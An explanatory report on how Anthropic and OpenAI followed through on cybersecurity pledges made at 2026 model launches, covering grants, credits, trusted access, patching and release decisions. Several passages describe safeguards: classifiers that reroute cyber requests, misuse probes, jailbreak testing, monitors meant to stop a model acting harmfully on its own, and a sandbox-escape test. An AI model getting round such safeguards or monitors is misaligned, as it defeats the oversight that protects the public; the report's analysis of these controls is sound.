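# Follow-through on defensive programs that AI developers announce at model launches

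## What do AI developers promise defenders when they launch a model?

A defensive pledge is a public promise of money, access, partnership or patching work that an AI developer makes to defenders, the people who protect software and networks, at or near a model's launch. On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company held it back from general release, along with a program for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations, access for eleven named partners and more than 40 other organizations, and a public report within 90 days. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made similar promises since 2023.

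### Why a model that finds flaws helps both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers never intended, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake. Attackers and defenders both start by finding the mistake, so a model that reads code well can help either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A programmer preparing a fix and an attacker planning a break-in would both make that request, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker would also hinder the programmer.

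An attacker needs only one flaw that works, but a defender who learns of a flaw has to confirm it, write a fix that breaks nothing else, ship the fix and get users to install it. When OpenAI launched its first grant program, it quoted the old security saying that defense must be right every time and an attacker only once, and replied that defenders have the advantage of being able to coordinate. Defenders can also close a flaw to every attacker at once, at least on machines that install the update.

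Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Silvanovich (2026) of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models now help attackers do this so fast that assuming no delay is a reasonable, though imperfect, model of their behavior.

Developers put much weight on giving defenders a head start, which is time with a capability before attackers or the public get a similar one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Project Glasswing as having provided such a window, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a narrowing "defender's window". The value of a head start depends on how much defenders can repair before it runs out. Six weeks after Glasswing launched, Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that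 the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The largest sums on offer consist of model use, which only partly fits this need. Models can draft patches and sort reports, but the shortage is mostly of people's time.

### The four kinds of pledge

Developers give dollar figures for grants and credits, which can mean either cash or usage credits. Cash can pay for anything, including the working hours of a maintainer, the person (often a volunteer) who looks after an open-source project and decides which fixes go in. Usage credits are prepaid use of the developer's own models, valued at list price. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* shows that OpenAI's $1 billion commitment in September 2026 was in usage credits.

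Cash counts as delivered when the payment arrives, and the recipient can confirm it. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, a statement from the receiving side, gives the same donation figures that Anthropic announced in April. Credits involve more steps. The developer sets a ceiling, accepts some applicants and awards them amounts, but a model works on code only when recipients use their credits. Each recipient knows its own balance, but the total is in the developer's billing records. The wording of the promise also matters. Anthropic committed "up to $100M" in one paragraph of its April announcement and "$100M" in another, and almost any sum would satisfy the first version. An open application form is not delivery either. OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states that expressing interest does not guarantee eligibility, funding or model access.

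Some developers promise open-source maintainers a free subscription. Anthropic launched its Claude for Open Source program in February 2026, offering six free months of a paid plan, but so quietly that many people missed it, according to FOSS Force's *Anthropic’s Claude for OSS Program Adds Codenotary’s immudb*. By 7 March OpenAI also had a six-month offer, which Rosa Del Mar's *Open Source Maintainer Subsidy As Developer Acquisition* (2026) treated partly as a way of winning customers. A summary on daily.dev took a similar view of both programs and raised the question of what happens when the six months end. A developer delivers on this promise when an accepted maintainer can log in and work. Maintainers can publicly report whether they were accepted, but only the developer knows how many people applied, got in and kept using the tools.

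In a partnership, the developer picks the defenders. The usual form is trusted access, which gives vetted defenders a stronger model than the public gets, or one with fewer blocks on what it will do. OpenAI used the term for the pilot it announced in February 2026. Glasswing worked the same way, and about 150 more organizations joined the original group under Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A developer has delivered when the partner's staff can run the restricted model on their own systems. Named partners can confirm this, but outsiders cannot ask organizations that the developer has not named. Companies also tend not to disclose what they find in their own private code until a fix appears in a product update.

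The last kind of promise is to find and patch flaws. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI conceded that "discovery alone does not protect users" and paired its models with engineers from Trail of Bits, a security firm, who check each finding before a maintainer sees it and help write the fix. This kind of promise is the easiest for outsiders to observe, because many open-source projects keep a public record of proposed changes. After one week, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 51 issues (entries in its list of problems) across 19 projects. Outsiders could check each of these, apart from the work still under private disclosure. Some patching efforts have many sponsors. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that about 20 founding members, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had launched Akrites, a shared security response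 team for critical open-source projects.

A single announcement often includes several kinds of promise. Patch the Planet also gives participating projects ChatGPT subscriptions and credits, and the Glasswing announcement pointed maintainers to Claude for Open Source.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library used by billions of devices. In March 2026 Anthropic logged a flaw in it that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents by which a website proves its identity. With a forged certificate, an attacker could host a fake bank site that looked perfectly legitimate to a visitor.

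A candidate finding is a suspected flaw that a model has reported but nobody has checked. Anthropic (2026) counts its candidates in open-source software on a public dashboard. Anthropic's accompanying glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), applies the term to every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, so the count includes mistakes. In the next stage, triage, people reproduce the problem, judge how severe it is and check whether it is already known.

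Anthropic's own security team triaged the certificate flaw, according to the company's record, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. Anthropic logged a second wolfSSL flaw a day later. An outside firm, Calif, triaged that one and rated its severity medium, while Claude had rated it high, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl*. The true positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that reviewers confirm as real. Anthropic counts real flaws that someone else had already reported and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix as true positives, so a rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of the reports gave a maintainer something new to repair.

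Anthropic privately reported the certificate flaw to wolfSSL on 26 March, the day it logged the finding, and wolfSSL acknowledged the report the same day. This is called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. The word "disclosed" on Anthropic's dashboard can mislead readers because it means that the company has reported a flaw to maintainers, and the public may not know about it, as a contributor to a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) pointed out in May. Some of those reports also skip triage, at the maintainer's request or because Anthropic sends them directly.

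Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while the maintainer is still working on it (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published in November, cut the company's window to 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the new limits apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and the 90-day limit still applies to earlier ones. Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

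wolfSSL released its patch on 8 April, thirteen days after the report and one day after the Glasswing launch. From then on the flaw was patched upstream, meaning in the project's own code. Even this stage has two parts, since a maintainer can accept a fix into the code well before publishing a version that contains it. For the second wolfSSL flaw the gap was five days. It can be longer: in February another mailing-list contributor, in a post archived by Openwall (2026), looked up fixes for flaws that Anthropic had described and found one for Ghostscript, a document-processing program, that was in the code but in no released version.

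Public identifiers are assigned separately from patches. A CVE is a number from the international CVE program for cataloguing known flaws, and a GHSA is a security advisory number from the code-hosting site GitHub. wolfSSL issued CVE-2026-5194 for the certificate flaw, reserving the number on 30 March and publishing it on 9 April, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026). The second flaw has both a CVE and a GHSA, and some fixed flaws have neither. Anthropic also counts identifiers whether or not a patch has shipped, which helps explain why its dashboard showed more identifiers (733) than patched flaws (629) on 2 November.

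Anthropic published its account of the certificate flaw on 2 June, 55 days after the patch. To let outsiders check such accounts, the company lists a hash for each finding. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who later receives the document can use it to confirm that the document matches. The check is of limited use for these two flaws. Anthropic withholds the document for the certificate flaw because it refers to other findings that are still private. The document for the second flaw is public, but its title, description and location fields are empty.

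Users then have to install the fix. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, distributes wolfSSL in its own packages. At one point Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* listed the development version as fixed and three older releases as vulnerable. Debian's notes for those releases call the flaw a minor issue, although Anthropic and wolfSSL had rated it critical. Debian's *DLA-4683-1* later fixed one of the three. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warned that older or unsupported hardware may never get the patch.

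### The main announcements

The list includes Claude Code Security, a code scanner that Anthropic offered to maintainers through early access. Its date comes from *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Security to Hunt Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Anderson, 2026). The month for Daybreak, OpenAI's umbrella program for cyber defense, comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*.

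- 2023: Cybersecurity Grant Program (OpenAI)
- 5 February 2026: Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI)
- 20 February 2026: Claude Code Security (Anthropic)
- February 2026: Claude for Open Source (Anthropic)
- By 7 March 2026: Codex for Open Source (OpenAI)
- 7 April 2026: Project Glasswing (Anthropic)
- May 2026: Daybreak (OpenAI)
- 2 June 2026: expansion of Project Glasswing (Anthropic)
- 22 June 2026: Patch the Planet (OpenAI)
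- 25 June 2026: Akrites (Linux Foundation, with Anthropic, OpenAI and others)
- 21 August 2026: Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic)
- 3 September 2026: Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI)
- 6 October 2026: expanded Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic)

### Delivery, persistence and effect

Follow-through means that a developer delivered what it pledged, kept the program going after the launch and reported the outcomes. This is separate from whether the program made anyone safer, so a program can succeed on one and fail on the other.

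A developer has delivered on a promise if recipients got what it promised. Anthropic announced its $4 million in donations as money it had already given, so that pledge was complete or nearly complete on launch day, with nothing left to continue. A developer that promises maintainers a six-month subscription breaks no promise by letting it lapse after six months, but maintainers who have come to rely on the tool still lose it.

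A program can also last without much evidence of delivery. OpenAI's grant program began with a fund of $1 million, and in February 2026 the company routed a further $10 million in credits through it. The program had evidently survived, but outsiders can't tell from that how much of either sum anyone spent. Conversely, a program can lose its separate identity while its members keep their access. In October Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into one tier of its Cyber Verification Program. Someone tracking only the name might record that the project ended, even though its members may have noticed little change.

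Effect is the hardest of the three to establish. Anthropic reported the wolfSSL certificate flaw promptly and wolfSSL patched it within two weeks, yet the owner of an old router may be no safer. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers learn from patches, that owner may be worse off once the fix is public. A flaw might also have been fixed without Anthropic's program. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSL, another cryptography library, which the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Anyone counting patches would credit Anthropic's program with that repair unless they compared the dates.

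## How have these promises been used in decisions to release or withhold a model?

A defensive pledge can play any of three roles in a developer's decision whether to release a model. It is a condition if the developer could not justify the release without it. It is a benefit if the developer counts the help to defenders as a reason for release and weighs it against the harm that attackers could do. It is an accompaniment if the developer announces it with the model but the case for release would be the same without it. Pledges made at the same launch can play different roles. For example, a developer may need its access program to justify the release but not its grants.

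Developers don't use these labels, so readers have to infer what part a promise played in a decision from the developer's published reasons. The most useful documents are each company's own rules for dangerous models and its system cards, which report a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Executives may also have had reasons that they never published.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. An earlier OpenAI post on cyber resilience defined a High model as one that can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". This rule sets a minimum for safeguards, so a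 large grant to defenders could not make up for weak safeguards.

In February those safeguards consisted of training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and using automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that both could hinder legitimate security work, and described trusted access as a way to reduce that problem. Dropping the trusted access pilot would not have made GPT-5.3-Codex more dangerous, but it would have made the model less useful to security professionals.

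Trusted access may still have influenced the safeguards indirectly. A developer that can offer defenders a way around its blocks is freer to make them stricter for everyone else. The new credits, by contrast, only accompanied the release. OpenAI introduced them with the words "in addition" and did not argue that anything depended on them.

OpenAI acted because it expected other companies to soon offer many models with similar skills, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It wanted its own models to strengthen defense "from the outset". This is a loose argument from benefit because the post includes no estimate of how much defenders or attackers stood to gain.

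### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a small number of partners instead of selling it to everyone or keeping it inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the skills that made it valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks "if broadly available", so the company limited access "to prioritize its use for cyber defense". Helping defenders was thus the benefit that justified releasing the model at all.

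The release also depended on the choice of partners. Anthropic listed two protections against misuse by hackers: probes, which read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and "restricted access to carefully vetted partners". The company decided not to block the requests that its probes flagged, so that partners could use the model for defense, but it planned to block many such requests in models for general release. Preventing misuse by partners therefore relied heavily on the vetting, because a dishonest partner would have left evidence for Anthropic to find afterwards, but the probes would not have stopped the work.

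The card explains the decision without mentioning the credits or donations that Anthropic announced the same day, so its reasoning does not depend on either.

No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. According to a footnote in the card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and the card's summary of it covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not people using the model to hack. Anthropic used its own judgment instead, which was probably better than following the policy to the letter, but it meant that no published rule specified when the restriction should end.

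The Mythos Preview launch announcement came closest to setting a test for wider release. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, but hoped eventually to let its customers use models of the same class. It first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to refine on a less capable Opus model. It did not require any particular result from Project Glasswing, so it could have met its test for wider release even if the partners had patched nothing.

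### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

The wider release came on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's system card for the pair, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners, starting with the members of Glasswing. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5 for misuse. If they detect a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said that at least one safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

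Anthropic justified the launch by saying the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Most of its evidence concerned jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. People seeking a reward spent more than 1,000 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

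Anthropic cited the safeguards to explain why the model was ready, and did not mention the number of flaws that Glasswing's partners had fixed. This was consistent with its statements in April. Glasswing's role in June was to give a few defenders the cyber capabilities that were unavailable to everyone else in Fable 5. Trusted access had played a similar role for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic later described the launch differently, writing in August that its goal had always been to bring Mythos-level defense to as many defenders as it safely could and calling Fable 5 "the first step". That description is odd because Fable 5 routes cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Fable 5 may have helped defenders by giving Anthropic practice with the safeguards, but ordinary users got little new help with security work.

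The same August post gives a better example of a release that depended on a defensive program. Anthropic let its Enterprise customers use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, its code scanner. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic argued that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because an attacker can steer the model toward harmful work, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output. Its published case for offering Mythos 5 to these customers therefore depends on the tool's limits, which serve as the safeguard.

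### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. The company now believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard its framework requires.

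The post also calls helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach". The sentences that follow discuss inconvenience to legitimate users, not whether the release depended on OpenAI's programs for defenders. OpenAI expected the safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI would later expand access through Daybreak Blue, the tier of its defender program for common security work.

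OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives the fuller argument. The company's Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The evidence included a set of jailbreak attempts in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

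OpenAI includes trusted access among the safeguards because it reserves the most sensitive capabilities for people the company has vetted. The card's test results show how much is reserved. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real), while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For staged attacks that test an organization's defenses, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

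These numbers show that OpenAI's case for release depends on restricting the public's access, but not on helping defenders. The case would fail if everyone got the Daybreak Blue version, but it would still hold if nobody did, although defenders would lose a useful tool. Vetting users also does not address the other danger in OpenAI's analysis, that the model might take harmful action on its own initiative. For that, OpenAI relied on training and on monitors that can stop a task.

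OpenAI announced its largest pledge, the $1 billion for frontline defenders, on the day it published the card. The announcement does not mention Astra, and the pledge does not appear in the card's section on safeguards. OpenAI's published case for the release therefore did not depend on the pledge.

In its published analysis, OpenAI considers how far Astra reduces the expertise, time and cost of an attack, but does not lower its estimate of the risk to account for help given to the targets. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the money is a benefit because better-defended utilities and banks make any misuse of Astra less harmful. The internal report has more detail, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI considered this privately.

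### Dates of restricted and general release

| Model | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None (trusted access pilot announced the same day) | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 9 June 2026, with blocks on cyber work |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026; through Claude Security from 21 August | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Planned for the days after 3 September, with blocks on cyber work |

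Fable 5 came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but some partners had access to Mythos Preview before it was announced. Anthropic said that day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, also argued that launch partners had early access, and complained that Anthropic published its risk analysis late. Anthropic's own staff got their first version on 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5, so the earliest partners probably had between 63 and 105 days. Organizations that joined in the 2 June expansion had one week.

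Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported the general release on 9 June, which did not give the public everything the partners had. Attackers still had to get past the classifiers to use the model's full hacking skills.

Astra's dates are less exact. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a specific time frame for the broad release. On 3 September, Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quoted the company as saying it was releasing the model that day to "a limited set of organizations" and would extend it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the initial limit as a way to let businesses address vulnerabilities. If so, businesses had days to do this, compared with weeks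 for Anthropic's partners. Defenders waiting for Daybreak Blue may have had no lead over the public, since OpenAI's posts gave no date for expanding it.

### The criticism that the programs are publicity

A company that declares its model too dangerous to sell is advertising how capable the model is. If it then hands out credits for its own products, it may also be recruiting customers. Rosa Del Mar made the same point about free subscriptions for maintainers, and it fits the terms of Glasswing too. Once the credits ran out, Anthropic would charge participants $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Mythos as a focal point for the company as it pushed to go public. In September, Semafor remarked that OpenAI's phased release echoed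 Anthropic's, while OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative.

Developers say the programs give defenders a head start, as OpenAI did in August when writing about Astra. In April, Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. This is a good reason to help defenders, but it applies whether or not the developer releases a model, and a release can itself shorten the time defenders have. Anthropic credits Glasswing with giving defenders time, but that was partly time before Anthropic's own release of Fable 5.

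There is also evidence that the danger behind the Mythos decision was real. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi attributes OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model, to general caution about the unknown, but argues that releasing Mythos Preview would have given anyone with a credit card unknown exploits for nearly all software. Outside tests reported in Anthropic's system card support a narrower version of the claim. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. However, it failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program.

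A program can be good publicity and still help defenders, so the company's motive matters less than what it gave up. Anthropic presumably lost revenue by keeping Mythos Preview off the general market, so publicity is a weak explanation for why it withheld the model. The criticism that these programs are publicity applies more strongly to pledges that only accompany a release, such as OpenAI's $1 billion. The developer gets favorable coverage on launch day, and if it later delivers less than it promised, its published case for releasing the model is unaffected.

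## Were the grants and credits handed out, and what did they buy?

Anthropic paid the $4 million in cash it announced with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The recipients have reported security work, although outsiders can link only some of it to that money. Credits are harder to trace. OpenAI named four recipients of a $10 million pledge without saying what each received. Fifteen weeks after Anthropic launched its $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, no recipient was publicly known. Neither company has said in its announcements of these programs how much credit the recipients have used.

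| Pledge | Sum and form | Recipients named | Paid or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grant program, 2023 | $1 million in credits or cash | None in the 2025 update, which counts 28 projects | Not stated |
| OpenAI grant program, February 2026 | $10 million in credits | Socket, Semgrep, Calif, Trail of Bits | Not stated |
| Project Glasswing credits, April 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits | Launch partners, without amounts | Not stated |
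| Project Glasswing donations, April 2026 | $4 million in cash | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF; Apache Software Foundation | Paid |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | $35 million in credits | None found | Not stated |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | $1 billion in subsidized access and support | One pilot partner, without an amount | Not stated |

### Why credits and cash differ

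Unlike cash, credits can't pay for a maintainer's time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) forbid recipients from transferring, exchanging or selling their credits or redeeming them for cash, and limit each grant to the approved project. A team with $50,000 in credits but nobody to check the model's output can't sell some of them to pay a reviewer.

Anthropic is short of reviewers too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had more than 29,000 candidate findings in October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. More credits for scanning would have added to the backlog of unreviewed findings. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) made the same objection to the Defender Advantage Fund, saying that "credits are not maintainers" and that such a fund helps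 projects that already have people to run the model.

A dollar of credits may also cost the developer much less than a dollar. List prices normally include a margin over the cost of running the model, and developers lose revenue only if the recipient would otherwise have paid. Outsiders don't know the margin or how much recipients would have paid, so they can't calculate what a credit pledge cost the developer.

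Credits do have advantages. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, argued in April that maintainers need free access because the best security tools have long been a luxury for organizations with large budgets. Cash alone also would not have let an open-source foundation use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic restricted access to the model.

### OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI started the program in 2023 with $1 million, which it offered in increments of $10,000 as credits, direct funding or an equivalent. It preferred practical tools and methods, such as automatic patching or help sorting security incidents, and wanted recipients to share their work as widely as possible.

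Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported more than 1,000 applications and 28 funded research projects, an acceptance rate below 3%. If each project received at least $10,000 and OpenAI never enlarged the $1 million fund, the company awarded between $280,000 and $1 million. The update does not give the total.

The update also gives few results. OpenAI wrote that it had gained "critical insights" into secure code generation, automated defense and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. It named none of the 28 projects and described no specific finding. Some projects may have published papers or tools, as the program intended, but readers cannot use the update to find them. OpenAI also introduced microgrants in the update, which are small awards of credits for trying out ideas quickly.

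On 5 February 2026 OpenAI increased the program's size tenfold with a new $10 million, all of it in credits. It wanted teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The credits were better suited to lowering the computing bills of firms already doing this work than to paying a researcher to try an untested idea, as the 2023 fund could have done.

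Seventy days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named four initial recipients. Socket and Semgrep work on the security of the software supply chain, the outside code that programmers build into their own products. Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human vulnerability researchers. OpenAI did not state an amount for any of the four.

Socket published its own account, *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* (Gooding, 2026), the same day. It explained that Socket uses OpenAI's models to check newly published packages (reusable pieces of code) for signs of an attack. The system had identified a malicious package used to compromise Axios, a popular JavaScript library, within six minutes after the package was published. This happened before Socket announced the grant, however, and Gooding noted that the company had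 been investing in the approach since before OpenAI's programs existed.

Socket's website also advertises a $60 million funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. With that much funding, Socket might well have paid for the same model use without the credits. In that case, the credits saved Socket money but made little difference to the people it protects. A grant to a small nonprofit would be more likely to pay for work that nobody would otherwise have done.

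### OpenAI's $1 billion for frontline defenders

In its September announcement, OpenAI said it was "targeting" the $1 billion "to be consumed over the next six months". That period ends around 3 March 2027 and was about half over by early December.

This pledge is stricter than most because it requires the credits to be "consumed." OpenAI could award $1 billion in credits and still miss its target if utilities and town governments left them unused. But the six months are only a target, so if recipients had used $300 million by March, OpenAI could still honor the commitment by keeping the offer open.

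OpenAI would have to provide about $5.5 million of support a day to use the whole $1 billion on time. It said in September that about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. Split among that many recipients, $1 billion comes to $500,000 each. That is a lot of model use for a rural water utility with a small technical staff, so OpenAI would need many more recipients or some very heavy users.

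What counts toward the $1 billion is also unclear. OpenAI describes it in one place as subsidized access, and in another as access plus training, technical support and partnerships. TNW's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* also reported credits, access, training and support. Credits have a list price, but OpenAI would have to decide how much an hour of an engineer's help is worth.

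Discounts raise a similar problem. A week after the launch, OpenAI offered every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price. A city that used $100,000 worth would pay $50,000. If OpenAI counts the other $50,000 toward its $1 billion pledge, it can meet part of that pledge by selling to new customers at a discount.

OpenAI launched the program with a pilot for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports the security teams of American state and local governments. It also said it planned to include partner countries "in the coming weeks", and 20 days later it announced that it would offer Daybreak to the government of Ukraine for defending civilian infrastructure. The offer was prompt, but it is an early step, and OpenAI has not yet shown how much Ukraine's teams have used the access.

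A smaller OpenAI program, which supported the kind of work the larger one is meant to support, gives some idea of what the money could buy. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. The company says teams used this support to review code and settings, confirm findings, and develop and check patches without interrupting water service. OpenAI did not name the utilities or give the number of fixes.

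A web search and a news search found no figure for credits used under the $1 billion program. OpenAI's announcement could not have included one, since the program had only just begun. In *Security*, OpenAI's list of its security posts, no title dated from 4 August to 30 September 2026 is about credit use. The lack of a figure means little because the program is still so new.

### Anthropic's $4 million in donations

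The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, received $1.5 million of the $4 million. Its *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives an annual budget of nearly $3 million, so the gift equals about half its annual budget.

The stated purpose of the money changed within a day. On 7 April the Apache Software Foundation (2026) said the $1.5 million donation would help fund its build systems, security processes, project services and community support. On 8 April the foundation launched a Responsible AI Initiative, and the same $1.5 million made up most of the initiative's initial funding (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). The foundation plans to run the initiative for at least three years and aims to raise $10 million for it.

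FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) complained that an infrastructure grant had quietly become seed money. The complaint is partly fair. The initiative gives Apache's security and tooling teams access to AI models, which fits an infrastructure grant, but it also covers hackathons, conference sessions and possibly travel. Anthropic had said only that its donations would help maintainers "respond to this changing landscape", which could describe either use.

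The other $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega, which makes security grants to open-source projects, and to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). This may not have been new money, because on 17 March, three weeks before the Mythos launch, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic and other companies, to be managed by the same two organizations.

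Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* lists five funders: Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, and Microsoft with its subsidiary GitHub. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, put its own share at $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. If the five split the cost equally, Anthropic also gave $2.5 million, the same sum it announced in April for the same two organizations. Because the amount, recipients and timing match, Anthropic probably announced one donation twice, although the announcements don't confirm this. In that case, the new cash that came with Mythos Preview would have been $1.5 million. An equal split would also mean that OpenAI gave $2.5 million in cash, more than its original grant fund.

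Alpha-Omega has produced several concrete results with its donors' money. Between September and November 2026, it published results from security audits of Mbed-TLS, a cryptography library, and vLLM, a program for running language models. It also paid for the first comprehensive outside audit of Hex, a package registry. One of its grants supported Drupal, a system for building websites, as the project handled 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months. Alpha-Omega also helped the Rust Foundation, which looks after the Rust programming language, fill a dedicated engineering post.

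Alpha-Omega funded audits and salaries, which credits can't buy, but it pools money from several companies, so these results can't be attributed to Anthropic's share. Alpha-Omega proposed judging the $12.5 million by whether maintainers reduce risk and fix serious flaws faster. Counts of audits and advisories are evidence of useful work, but showing whether fixes got faster would require repair times from before and after the grants.

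Adding up the donations could also count some money twice, because Alpha-Omega gave $250,000 to Apache's initiative and some of that may have originally come from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's $100 million in credits

Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, show how much work the credits could cover. Let *x* be the number of input tokens (text the model reads) and *y* the number of output tokens (text it writes), both in millions. The credits run out when

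25*x* + 125*y* = 100,000,000.

$100 million would buy 4 trillion tokens at $25 per million if the model only read, or 0.8 trillion at $125 per million if it only wrote. A real scan does both. If the model reads nine tokens for each one it writes, ten million tokens cost 9 × $25 + $125 = $350, and $100 million buys about 2.9 trillion tokens.

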